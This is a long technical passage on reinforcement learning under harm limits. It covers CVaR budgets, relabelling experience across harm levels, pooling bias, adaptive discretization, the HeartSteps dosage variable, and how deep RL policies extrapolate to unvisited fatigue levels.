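Shared counts also help an agent that has to avoid very bad outcomes. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average total reward over the worst fraction τ of runs. Suppose a task returns a total reward X of 0 with probability 0.1, 0.5 with probability 0.4, and 1 with probability 0.5. For τ = 0.2, half of the worst runs return 0 and half return 0.5, so CVaR is 0.25. The average over all runs is 0.7.

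CVaR depends on the total for a whole run, so the agent has to remember what it has already earned. A standard formula shows what it needs to remember:

CVaR = max over b of [ b − E[max(0, b − X)] / τ ].

Here b is a target for the total reward, and max(0, b − X) is how far a run falls short of it. In the example, b = 0.5 gives 0.5 − (0.1 · 0.5)/0.2 = 0.25. The agent chooses a target at the start and subtracts each reward from it, giving b′ = b − r. The remainder is the variable added to the state. Researchers also call it a budget, but unlike a harm budget, it is the reward still needed to reach the target.

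*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) credits Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with showing that the agent can act optimally using only the base state and the remaining budget b. The paper's algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, estimates transitions from one set of counts per (s, a). The paper assumes that the agent knows the reward distribution, so the agent knows how b changes and does not have to explore different budgets.

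The simpler exploration bonus does not depend on b. A refined bonus still uses the shared counts but also depends on how much the next state can affect the shortfall. For example, once the agent has reached its target, the shortfall is zero whatever happens next, so only a small bonus remains.

The table shows the leading term of the regret over K episodes of T steps, without constants or logarithmic factors. Each episode's total reward is between 0 and 1.

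| Result | Condition on total reward | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, simple bonus | none | √(SATK)/τ |
| Wang and colleagues, refined bonus | none | √(SAK)/τ |
| Wang and colleagues, refined bonus | continuous, with a density above some positive minimum | √(SAK/τ) |
| Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, refined bonus | none | √(SAK/τ) |

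The number of budget levels does not appear in any of the bounds. Wang and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(SAK/τ) on some problems. For τ = 0.05, 1/τ is 20 and 1/√τ is about 4.5, so the improvement in the last two rows is large.

The condition in the third row is a problem for threshold harm. If rewards and injury penalties come in fixed amounts, the total takes only certain values and has no density. Chen shows that the same algorithm achieves the better bound without this condition. The bound depends on the variance of the shortfall, which Wang and colleagues had bounded by 1 in the general case. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most its mean. The agent chooses the target b with the highest estimated value of the expression in the CVaR formula, which is b minus 1/τ times the estimated mean shortfall. A target of 0 gives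 a value of 0, so the chosen target's value must be at least 0. The estimated mean shortfall is therefore at most τb, and so at most τ, which means the true variance exceeds τ by at most the estimation error.

Chen's full regret bound also contains lower-order terms proportional to 1/τ, and the leading term dominates them only when the number of episodes K exceeds about S²A²T⁴/τ². For the scheduling example with 50 steps and τ = 0.05, that is about 9 trillion episodes.

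As with Yu and colleagues' algorithm, the added variable mainly requires more computation. Wang and colleagues round every reward up to a multiple of η, which adds at most KTη/τ to the regret. They choose η = 1/√K, so the computing time is of order S²A·T·K². With this choice, the bound on the added regret is T√K/τ, which grows as fast with K as the leading term, although they describe the added regret as lower order. In the scheduling example, this bound is about 29 times the leading term. A finer grid would reduce it without any new data, but the computing time grows with 1/η².

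Shared counts require few enough base states to count the visits to each one. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) adds the same budget variable to problems with *low-rank* transitions, in which a few features determine the probabilities of the next state.

### Replaying one transition at many harm levels

Many learning algorithms never estimate transition probabilities, so they have no counts to share. *Q-learning*, for example, stores a value for each combination of s, h and a. After each step, it moves one of these values towards the reward just received plus the best stored value at the next state. In the scheduling example, 6,000 steps would update at most 6,000 of the 12,060 values.

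The agent can still share data by *relabelling* its experience. It takes a real transition from s to s′, supposes a different starting harm level, and calculates the next level and the damage from the known formulas. Suppose a worker at a fatigue level of 0.2 does intense work and ends at 0.48. If the worker had started at 0.5, the next level would have been 0.75, which is still safe. If the worker had started at 0.6, it would have been 0.84, which is above the threshold, so the agent can learn about an injury that didn't happen. If the agent relabels every transition at all 201 levels, it updates each stored value 100 times in 6,000 steps, provided the steps are spread evenly over the 60 pairs of s and a.

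Toro Icarte and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, developed this method for tasks with several stages. A *reward machine* is a finite list of stages, each with its own reward function, and rules for moving between them. In one of their examples, an agent must fetch coffee and then take it to an office. If it reaches the office without coffee, an agent using ordinary Q-learning learns only that this earns nothing. With relabelling, the agent also learns how to reach the office, which will be useful once it has the coffee.

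Q-learning with relabelled data provably converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The usual convergence proof still applies because each imagined transition has the correct probability, P(s′ | s, a). A reward machine can't count without limit, so it can't represent harm that grows forever. It can represent a harm level rounded to 201 values, with one stage per value.

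Relabelling takes more computation, because the agent makes 201 updates per step instead of one. Three harm variables would have about 8 million combinations, so the agent would have to relabel each transition at a small sample of them. The agent also needs an *off-policy* method, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that the agent's current policy would not have chosen. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent adds the relabelled transitions to the stored experience it uses to train its neural network.

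The relabelled copies are not independent observations. If an unlikely next state follows an action, all 201 copies contain it. Ten visits to (s, a) therefore provide the same ten samples of the next base state at every harm level, not 2,010 independent samples.

Toro Icarte and colleagues report that relabelling can be very effective for learning with reward machines. A later review, *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023), notes that it outperformed the other methods in most of their test environments, with both tabular and deep learning algorithms. Relabelling saves little data on tasks where the agent rarely needs to act at other harm levels.

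*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to fairness, which can also depend on history. In one example, an agent gives 24 doughnuts to three children. To choose who gets the next one, it must remember how many each child already has. There are 2,925 possible tallies of up to 24 doughnuts, compared with about 282 billion orders in which to hand out all 24. The paper's algorithm, FairQCM, adds imagined experiences to the agent's training data. This suits the problem because giving a child a doughnut adds one to that child's count whatever the tally. An agent that assigns tiring work could likewise generate imagined experiences from one real assignment.

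Alamdari and colleagues found that FairQCM learned fair policies from less data than methods that used the entire history or a neural network with its own memory. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of relabelling, because a short tally is also much easier to learn from than a full history.

### When relabelled data are wrong

Relabelling is correct only if the next base state would have had the same probabilities at the imagined harm level. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states this condition for reward machines, which must not change how the environment behaves. Shared counts require the same condition, and harm feedback violates it.

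Suppose a worker finishes a task with probability 0.9 when rested and 0.5 when exhausted, and a careful agent collects 95% of its data from rested workers. If the agent ignores fatigue when it pools the data, its estimate approaches 0.95 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0.5 = 0.88 for everyone. This is nearly right for rested workers but far too high for exhausted ones, and more data from the same mix would make the agent more confident without correcting the error.

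A designer can also break the condition by accident. If the base state includes the worker's recent mistakes, and tired people make more of them, the next base state depends on fatigue even if the rest of the workplace does not. The reward can also depend on fatigue. If tired workers produce less, the agent cannot copy a reward observed at a low harm level to a higher one, and has to know or learn how output falls with fatigue. Relabelling also carries any mistake in the harm update into the data. If the true recovery factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9, intense work from an imagined level of 0.55 leads to about 0.82, but the relabelled data record 0.795, just below the threshold.

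The agent cannot use relabelled data to test the condition, because it generated those data by assuming that the condition holds. It therefore needs to store the actual harm level with every real transition. It can then check whether the same action in the same base state leads to different results at low and high harm levels, if it has observations at both.

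## Learning from data when harm changes how people respond

Suppose that fatigue now affects the work itself. A worker in the scheduling example finishes a task with probability 0.95 − 0.5h, which is 0.90 at a harm level of 0.1 and 0.60 at 0.7. The agent can still calculate the next harm level, but the next base state now depends on h as well:

P(s′, h′ | s, h, a) = P(s′ | s, h, a) · 1[h′ = f(h, s, a)].

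Shared counts and relabelling worked because the first factor did not contain h. When harm changes how people respond, the agent has to observe people at or near each harm level, or assume a formula that connects the levels.

### How pooling biases the estimate

If the agent pools 900 observations at a harm level of 0.1 with 100 at 0.7, it estimates that every worker will finish a task with probability 0.87. Suppose a colleague could take over any task and finish it with probability 0.75. At 0.7 the agent should hand the task over, but the pooled estimate leads it to leave the task with the tired worker, which reduces the expected number of finished tasks by 0.15 per decision.

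The estimate also depends on the agent's schedule. If the agent continues until half of its data come from tired workers, the pooled estimate falls to 0.75. The agent then has no reason to prefer a rested worker to the colleague, although the rested worker still finishes with probability 0.90.

Keeping separate counts for each of the 201 harm levels removes this bias but brings back the 12,060 combinations. A compromise is to pool observations only within bands of similar harm levels. The table assumes 1,000 observations of one action in one base state, spread evenly from h = 0 to h = 1.

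| Band width | Observations per band | Largest bias within a band | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 0.16 | 160 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.016 |

The best cell width is roughly where the random error equals the bias. With d harm variables, a cell of width w contains a share w^d of the N observations, so the random error is about 1/√(N·w^d), while the bias is proportional to w. Ignoring constants, the two are equal at w = N^(−1/(d+2)), and the total error shrinks at the same rate as N grows.

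### The price of assuming only smoothness

Learning over a continuous range requires some structural assumption of this kind. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even with finitely many states, regret must grow with the square root of their number.

Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu (2019), in *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, assume that the *Q-function* is Lipschitz. This function gives the value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. Like the earlier rounding guarantee based on the Wasserstein distance, this assumption allows a computed harm level but excludes a penalty that jumps at a threshold. Over K episodes of T steps, their algorithm has regret of at most order

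T^(5/2) · K^((d+1)/(d+2)),

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of continuous dimensions of states and actions together. With a short list of actions and finitely many base states, d is the number of harm variables. Dividing by K gives an average loss per episode that shrinks as K^(−1/(d+2)), the same rate as the error from pooling within bands. The table ignores all constants, including the dependence on T.

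| Harm variables | Regret grows as | Episodes for an average loss of 0.1 | Episodes for an average loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K^(1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | K^(2/3) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | K^(4/5) | 100,000 | 10 billion |

In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on these powers of K by more than logarithmic factors. The lower bound comes from *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information* (Slivkins, 2009), which covers one-step problems in which an agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a payoff. Sinclair and colleagues extend the bound to longer tasks by placing T such problems in a row.

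The proof uses a problem in which one action is slightly better than others that look the same. Suppose the harm scale has ten bands, and in each band one action succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the rest. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1/0.1² = 100 trials, and trials in one band don't help the agent find the better action in another, so it needs about 1,000 trials in total. With three harm variables of ten bands each, there are 1,000 combinations of bands, and the agent needs about 100,000 trials.

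A method can easily do worse than the lower bound. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm that averages over nearby states, with weights that fall with distance. Its regret bound grows as K^(2d/(2d+1)), which matches the lower bound for one harm variable. With three harm variables, reaching an average loss of 0.1 would take 10 million episodes by this bound.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and T = 50, no policy can lose more than 50 per episode. With one harm variable, the upper bound from Sinclair and colleagues falls below 50 only after about 44 million episodes, even when its numerical constants are left out. The lower bound has a smaller power of T, so learning may take far fewer episodes, but smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that it will be fast.

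### Grids that adapt to the data

Sinclair and colleagues' algorithm divides states and actions into finer regions as it collects data, instead of using a fixed grid. For each step of the task, it starts with one region covering all states and actions, and it stores one optimistic value estimate per region. The agent finds the regions that contain its current state, chooses an action from the one with the highest estimate, and updates that estimate. If the whole space has size 1, a region of radius r splits into regions of half the radius after 1/r² visits, including visits to the larger regions it came from. A region of radius 1/4 splits after 16 visits, and one of radius 1/8 after 64. By then, the random error has fallen to about the size of the region, so splitting it becomes worthwhile.

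In the worst case, regret with an adaptive grid grows with the same power of K as with the fixed grid in *Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019), but the designer doesn't have to choose the spacing in advance. An adaptive grid does better when most actions are clearly bad, because the agent soon stops refining its estimates for them. The *zooming dimension* measures this advantage by counting only state-action pairs that are close to optimal. *Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces* (2020) gave the first proof that regret in multi-step problems can scale with this smaller dimension.

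The proven advantage is limited for harm variables. Every harm level has a best action, so the near-optimal pairs of harm level and action still cover the whole harm scale. Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu (2021) show in *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* that the zooming dimension is at least the number of state dimensions minus one, and the bounds in their general examples are never below the number of state dimensions. The savings come from the actions. If the agent chooses a dose from a continuous range and the value has a single, well-rounded peak at the best dose, the zooming dimension with one harm variable is at most 1.5 instead of 2. Reaching an average loss of 0.1 then takes about 3,200 episodes instead of 10,000. An agent that chooses only among rest, moderate work and intense work gets no such saving, because it has no continuous action dimension to reduce.

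The same paper analyses a version of the algorithm that estimates the probabilities of the next state. For three state variables and a zooming dimension of 3, this version's bound requires a million episodes instead of 100,000. The difference comes from estimating where the state moves next, which an agent with a known harm update can calculate instead.

In practice, adaptive grids may save more than the theory proves, because they refine only the regions the agent visits. Sinclair and colleagues tested them in a simulated search for oil. When locations had two dimensions, the fixed grids were too large for efficient learning, and the adaptive grids earned more. But the simulated agent could move almost directly to any location. A harm level builds up over many steps, so the result is weak evidence about how much adaptive grids would save for fatigue or lost trust.

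### Assuming a formula: the HeartSteps dosage variable

An agent can learn from far less data if it knows the shape of the relationship between the harm level h and the probability of finishing. If the relationship is linear, the agent needs to estimate only an intercept and a slope for each action and base state, and every observation helps to estimate both.

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, used this approach in a mobile health app. The app decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity to people with mildly raised blood pressure. Suggestions may increase walking in the next half hour, but frequent messages can become a burden or lose their effect. The algorithm therefore tracks a *dosage* x, which it updates by

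x′ = 0.95x + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision, and x′ = 0.95x otherwise.

This is the recovering harm update with λ = 0.95. Dosage approaches 20 if the app sends a suggestion every time, and it halves in just under three days without messages.

The team chose the recovery factor, λ, using data from an earlier 42-day study of 37 inactive adults, in which the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.3 at each decision. They tried several values of λ in a regression. Dosage had a significant influence on how well suggestions worked when λ was relatively large, and the team chose 0.95. The algorithm keeps λ fixed during the trial.

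Each night, the algorithm updates its estimate of how a suggestion changes the logarithm of the step count in the next 30 minutes. This effect is a linear function of dosage, location, use of the app and how much the person's activity varies at that time of day. The starting estimates come from the earlier study.

The algorithm also estimates what a suggestion costs later. Apart from a correction for other messages the app may send, this cost is

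η(x) = γ · [V(0.95x) − V(0.95x + 1)],

where V is the expected future reward at a given dosage. To keep V simple, Liao and colleagues assume that the person's location and other circumstances are independent from one decision to the next. A suggestion can then affect the future only through dosage, and the algorithm solves a Bellman equation over dosage and whether the person is available. It sends a suggestion with the probability, given the data so far, that the immediate benefit exceeds η(x). This probability always stays between 0.1 and 0.8, which keeps the algorithm learning and allows researchers to analyse the data later.

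In a simulation built from the earlier study, the algorithm earned a higher total reward for 29 of 37 participants than a standard method that considers only the immediate benefit. The average gain was about 30 over 450 decisions, or 0.07 per decision, measured in the logarithm of steps. However, the simulated people responded to dosage through the same linear formula that the algorithm assumed, which favours the algorithm. The two methods also estimated the immediate benefit differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of tracking dosage.

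The first eight participants in the real trial took on average 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision than in an initial week without suggestions. The trial had no control group, and other features of the app might explain the increase. The dosage method reacted slowly to one participant, whose response to suggestions began to fall around 10 July but whose sending probability did not start to fall until about 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the estimate of future harm needed improvement. A later trial with 91 users kept a dosage variable, and *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses it to develop a resampling check on whether an algorithm's apparent adaptation to individuals is real or due to chance.

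### Bandits with habituation and recovery

Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, give a separate level to each type of message. In its simplest form, their update is

x′ = λx + b · 1[the agent sent this type of message] + k,

with a limit at each end of the scale. The numbers λ, b and k are known. The agent has to estimate the starting level and the parameters that determine how the expected reward depends on x. Because the update contains no randomness, these few unknowns fix the entire path of x for any sequence of messages. The estimation error therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, however finely x varies.

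Under suitable conditions, their algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of time, whereas the regret of algorithms that ignore habituation grows in proportion to time. In the earlier messaging example, an agent that settles on sending a message at every step instead of every second step loses 0.1 successes per step, or 100 over 1,000 steps.

Mintz and colleagues report that, in a simulation, their algorithm increased walking by about 1,000 steps a day compared with other methods. They took the simulation's parameters from a trial on physical activity and weight loss but generated the responses with their own habituation model, so the result shows how much an agent can gain if that model is right.

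### When the formula is wrong

A straight line fitted to data can give a wrong prediction with a small standard error far from that data. Suppose the agent fits a line to 1,000 observations spread evenly between harm levels h = 0 and h = 0.4. If the line is correct, the estimated probability of finishing has a standard error of about 0.01 at h = 0.2 and 0.05 at h = 0.7. Now suppose that workers finish with probability 0.9 up to h = 0.5 and 0.3 above it. The agent's data show no decline, so it predicts about 0.9 at h = 0.7. More observations below h = 0.4 would reduce the reported standard error without correcting the prediction.

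An incorrect recovery factor can cause the agent to resume sending too early. If the algorithm uses 0.95 but the true factor is 0.98, about three quarters of the burden remains when the algorithm calculates that half is gone.

HeartSteps is partly protected against a wrong formula. Its regression subtracts the probability of sending a suggestion from the action, so with a probability of 0.4, a suggestion counts as +0.6 and no suggestion as −0.4. If the model underestimates by e how much a person would walk without a suggestion, the error contributes 0.4 · 0.6e − 0.6 · 0.4e = 0 on average. The estimated effect of a suggestion therefore stays unbiased if the formula for the effect itself is correct. If that formula is wrong too, the method gives a linear approximation of the effect.

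This protection does not cover η(x). To calculate the future harm, the algorithm also uses its estimate of how much people walk without a suggestion, including how much that walking falls as dosage rises. If that estimate is wrong, the agent can judge the immediate benefit correctly and still send too many messages.

### Why there is little data at high harm

The learning guarantees based on smoothness require experiments that a designer may be unable to justify. Sinclair and colleagues' algorithm gives every untried region the highest possible value, so the agent keeps trying an action until the data show it is bad. In the scheduling example, it would give exhausted workers intense tasks until enough of them had failed or been injured. The resulting losses would count toward regret, but counting them would not prevent them. If the 1,000 episodes in the earlier calculation were spread evenly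 over the harm scale, 200 would involve levels above the injury threshold of 0.8.

Random assignment at acceptable rates produces little information about high levels. With suggestions at 30% of decisions, as in the first HeartSteps study, dosage averages about 6 and usually stays between 3 and 9. Ten suggestions in a row would raise it from 6 to only 11.6, and the probability of that is about 6 in a million. In the second study, the app could send suggestions with a probability of up to 0.8, which would bring average dosage to at least 16 for someone who is always available. The linear formula would then have to predict responses well outside the range of the data it was based on.

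Existing records may include higher harm levels, but usually for reasons that also affect the outcome. Suppose half of all workers are unusually resilient and finish with probability 0.8 at h = 0.7, while the others finish with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6. If managers mostly give long shifts to resilient workers, so that they make up 90% of the records at this level, the recorded rate is 0.76. An agent that relied on this rate would overestimate an average worker's chance of finishing, and adding records from the same managers would not help. The agent could correct for resilience if the records included it, but it would have few records of less resilient workers to learn from.

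People who stop using the app create a similar bias. Suppose 100 people reach a high burden. If 60 of them leave and 20 of the remaining 40 respond, the response rate is 50% among those still present but 20% among everyone. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that missing responses may indicate disengagement rather than a neutral outcome. It also recommends that researchers report burden limits and the probability of each action as part of the policy.

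Recent work on adaptive interventions provides little direct evidence about accumulated burden. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025) describes a deployed learning system and finds that evenings were the most feasible time for interventions. However, it examines how receptivity varies with context, not with the number of earlier messages. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) adapts the bandits of Mintz and colleagues to trials that must keep enough randomness for later statistical analysis. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) includes habituation and the risk of disengagement, but in a simulator.

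If experiments at high harm are unacceptable, the agent can plan for the worst response consistent with its data. Suppose workers at h = 0.4 finish with probability 0.75, and the designer is confident that this probability changes by at most 0.5 per unit of harm. The probability at h = 0.7 must then be at least 0.60. If the designer is only confident that it changes by at most 2 per unit, the lower limit is 0.15, and the agent should avoid giving demanding tasks to workers at that level. An agent that never raises fatigue above 0.4 often doesn't need a better estimate, but some workers will arrive exhausted for reasons outside its control.

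## How deep reinforcement learning policies behave at harm levels they have not visited

Deep reinforcement learning represents policies and value functions with neural networks, usually because the base state has too many possible values for a table. In a table, the entry for an exhausted worker may be blank, but a network outputs an action at every harm level, including levels that never occurred in training. Its output doesn't show which actions are based on data.

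### The harm level as one more input

A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers of *units*. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights. The designer adds the harm level by appending h to the input list.

Adding the harm level as an input makes the network only slightly larger. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trained policies for several simulated machines, including a double pendulum whose state consists of 11 numbers. The pendulum's policy networks had two layers of 64 units. A network of that size with one output has 4,993 adjustable parameters, and one more input adds 64, or 1.3%. By contrast, a table with 201 harm levels is 201 times as large as a table without them.

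A deep reinforcement learning policy does not have to learn each harm level separately because it uses the same weights at all of them. Training at h = 0.3 therefore also changes the output at h = 0.31, where the change usually helps, and at h = 0.7, where it may not.

Between levels that occurred in training, the network *interpolates*. Suppose the data cover levels up to 0.6 and from 0.9 upwards, and damage jumps from 0 to 1 at a level of 0.8. A network that connects the two groups with a straight line predicts damage of 0.5 at 0.75, where the true value is 0, and 0.67 at 0.8, where it is 1. These errors are large, but the data still show that damage begins between 0.6 and 0.9, and a few observations in the gap would narrow that range.

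Beyond the trained levels, the network *extrapolates*. There are data on one side only, so nothing limits how wrong the output can be.

### The gap that careful behaviour leaves

In the scheduling example, suppose a careful manager always kept the worker's harm level h below 0.4. Intense work adds 0.3, so the manager could assign it only when h was below 0.111, because 0.9 · 0.111 + 0.3 = 0.4. Moderate work was possible when h was below 0.333. The manager's records therefore include rest at harm levels up to 0.4 but intense work only when the worker was almost fully rested, and they contain no injuries.

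An agent trains a network on these records to predict the damage from each action. Every recorded damage is 0, so a network that predicts 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly. With one step left and the worker's harm level at 0.7, the agent therefore has no reason to avoid intense work, even though it raises the level to 0.93 and injures the worker.

An agent that knows the harm update and the threshold can rule out this action by calculation. It still needs the network for anything it can't calculate, such as how an exhausted worker performs or where an unknown threshold lies.

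The outcome may be better if the agent itself learned to obey a limit of 0.4. Its policy then switches to rest at a harm level h of about 0.333, and the network's preference for rest grows with h near the edge of the data. If this trend continues beyond 0.4, the agent also rests a worker at 0.7. Behavior at an unvisited level thus depends on why the data stop where they do, and extrapolation may be safer from a policy that learned to avoid a limit than from a prediction based on uneventful records.

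The gap can widen during training. The algorithms of Jiang and colleagues give the accumulated cost to the network as an extra input. Every episode starts with a cost of zero, so high levels occur only if the agent's own actions lead to them. This can happen often early in training, when the policy is still poor, but it becomes rare as the policy improves.

Some algorithms store old experience and keep learning from it; Sootla and colleagues let one of their algorithms store a million steps. Others discard their data after each round of updates. Once an agent trained this second way has become safe, it trains almost entirely on low harm levels. Each update can still change its behaviour at high levels, but produces no data that would reveal the change.

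### Why a network misses an unseen threshold

Many networks use the *ReLU* function, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the base state is fixed, a ReLU network's output consists of straight segments as h varies, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. A network has finitely many units, so its output follows a single straight line after the last bend. Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that trained ReLU networks quickly approach straight lines outside the range of their training data.

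The table shows what this means for a network that has learned the damage perfectly up to h = 0.4 and then continues in a straight line with the same slope.

| True damage | Predicted at 0.7 | True at 0.7 | Predicted at 0.9 | True at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| h² | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0 below 0.8, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is correct for proportional damage. For h², it rises with the harm level but is too low, and the error grows with distance from the visited levels. For threshold harm, the prediction misses the injury entirely. A larger network would have the same problem, because the data don't indicate that the prediction should bend upwards at 0.8 rather than at some other level.

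Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. The double-pendulum policies of Sootla and colleagues used *tanh*, which levels off at −1 and 1. Far from the data, the output of such a network becomes nearly constant, so it has no jump at 0.8 either.

### Changing the budget after training

Sootla and colleagues provide some of the earliest evidence on how a trained policy behaves when the harm limit changes. Their method can be added to almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent's state includes its remaining harm budget z, which starts at the full budget and falls by the harm done at each step. Once z is negative, a fixed penalty replaces the normal reward. Since the budget enters only as the starting value of z, the designer can change it without retraining.

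Researchers trained separate policies for budgets of 40, 60 and 80 in a pendulum task, then tested the policies trained at 60 with starting budgets of 40 and 80. Each result covers five training runs with different random seeds and 100 test runs per trained policy. The transferred policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, but some test runs exceeded the limit at both 40 and 80.

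For a third set of policies, each training episode started with a random budget between 5 and 100. These policies stayed within the limits more reliably than the ones trained only at a budget of 60, although only about 11% of their training episodes started within 5 units of 40. Variety in the starting budget apparently mattered more than the number of episodes at any one budget.

All of these tests stay within the trained range or close to it. A policy trained at 60 has often had 40 left, just not at the start of an episode. When it starts with 80, remaining budgets between 60 and 80 are new to it, but this is harmless because an agent that behaves as if it had 60 left is only more careful than necessary, and it returns to familiar values as it uses up the budget. The experiment does not cover a worker who arrives at 0.7 when training never went beyond 0.4.

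Sootla and colleagues describe some of their policies as safe with probability one, because no test run broke the limit. Five training runs are too few to support this. If a fifth of all training runs produced an unsafe policy, there would still be a 33% chance that none of the five did.

### What the extra input contributes

In the same paper's double-pendulum tests with a budget of 40, removing the harm variable made the policy much too cautious. Costs fell far below the budget, and the reward also fell considerably. The agent could no longer tell how much of its budget was left, so it had to act as if little remained.

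Removing the variable hardly mattered in a second task, in which the agent swings up a single pendulum. The test runs all began near the same position, so they had similar budgets left at any moment. This case resembles that of the agent in the first section, which could count to five instead of recording harm. Sootla and colleagues point out that a designer who tests only on such a task may overlook the variable's effect.

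The variable also has little effect without a penalty. When Sootla and colleagues kept the variable but removed the penalty, the agent behaved much like one trained with no safety limit. Jiang and colleagues found that a very small penalty had nearly the same effect as none.

A very large penalty can also lower reward and cause more violations. Sootla and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 100,000 per step in the double-pendulum task, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average total reward was 72 with a penalty of 10, 84 with 1,000 and 76 with 100,000. At least 95% of test runs stayed within the budget at every setting, but penalties of 10,000 and above led to additional violations, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical difficulties. A steep jump is therefore hard for a network to learn even when the training data include levels on both sides.

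Adding one input to the state did not prevent learning in larger tasks. Sootla and colleagues also tested their agent in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with states of 46 or 56 numbers. With the smaller state and a harm budget of 20, the agent caused an average harm of 0.19 per episode, compared with 16.2 for an agent trained without a limit. Its average reward was 2.77, compared with 2.89 for the other agent. But at least 99% of its episodes had no harm, so these data show little about how it behaves when much of the budget is gone.

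Sootla and colleagues note that each additional limit adds an input to the policy and value networks, which could eventually make learning difficult, but they did not test several limits together. They also note that adjusting a penalty weight, without an added variable, may require less data. They suggest that an agent could recover some of the lost efficiency by using the known rule for updating the variable, as relabelling does.

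### Starting training at many harm levels

A designer can cover missing harm levels by starting training episodes at them. The difficulty depends on what the variable represents. A remaining budget is only a number in the agent's records, so the designer can set it to any value without hurting anyone. A worker's fatigue is a physical condition, so starting an episode at a fatigue level of 0.7 requires either an exhausted person or a simulator that models exhausted people accurately.

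Recovery limits how much an agent can learn from episodes that start at random harm levels. With a recovery factor of 0.9, only about 10% of any initial difference in the harm level is left after 22 steps. If a careful agent starts with a worker at 0.7 and lets them rest, the level falls below 0.4 at the sixth step. The episode then contributes six decisions above 0.4, all of them to rest. To learn what happens when such a worker does moderate work, the agent has to assign it occasionally, in simulation if possible.

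Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, tested random starting levels over a wider range of goals. Their agent tracks accumulated reward instead of harm, in a variable called *stock*, which they update by

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ converts past rewards to their present value. The agent learns to bring the sum of its starting stock and its discounted total reward as close to zero as possible, so with a starting stock of −3 it aims for a discounted total of 3. The network also predicts the whole distribution of future rewards, because the average alone does not show how close individual runs come to the target.

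Ávila Pires and colleagues ran their first test in a grid of 16 cells, some of which gave positive or negative rewards. They trained 30 agents separately, randomizing the starting stock, and tested each for 200 episodes per target. For eight targets from −8 to 7, the average error was at most 0.15. Part of this error occurred because no sequence of moves produces exactly the requested total. When the team requested totals that the agents had already produced, the error was at most about 0.03.

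The second test used the video game Pong, in which the agent had to win or lose points until it reached the requested score. Starting stocks in training ranged from −9 to 9. The table gives averages over 12 separately trained agents.

| Requested total | Average total | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
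| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

One trained network approximately reached six of the seven targets. It failed at 4, even though the corresponding starting stock, −4, was well inside the training range. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent rarely came close to a total of 4 during training, so it had little useful experience to learn from, despite training with the right starting stocks.

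Another possible explanation is that no policy could have reached a total of 4. Episodes lasted only 25 seconds, and discounting made each point count for less than 1, so a total of 4 required a lead of at least five points in that time. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Random starts alone were also not enough. An episode of Pong had 375 steps, compared with 16 in the grid, and the stocks later in an episode probably varied too little. The agent therefore also relabelled its stored experience with new random stocks before each update, which was valid because the stock does not affect the game. Ávila Pires and colleagues could not reproduce their Pong results without this relabelling.

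### Errors close to a limit

Precision can remain a problem even with good coverage. In another grid, Ávila Pires and colleagues gave the agent a choice between two exits. The first was three steps away at a cost of about 5.98, and the second was five steps away at no cost. The agent had to leave quickly without exceeding an allowed cost, and it received a penalty of 50 for each unit over the limit.

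With an allowance of 6, the short route is just permitted and is the better choice, but the agents almost always took the long one, averaging 4.93 steps. With an allowance of 7, they usually took the short route and averaged 3.40 steps.

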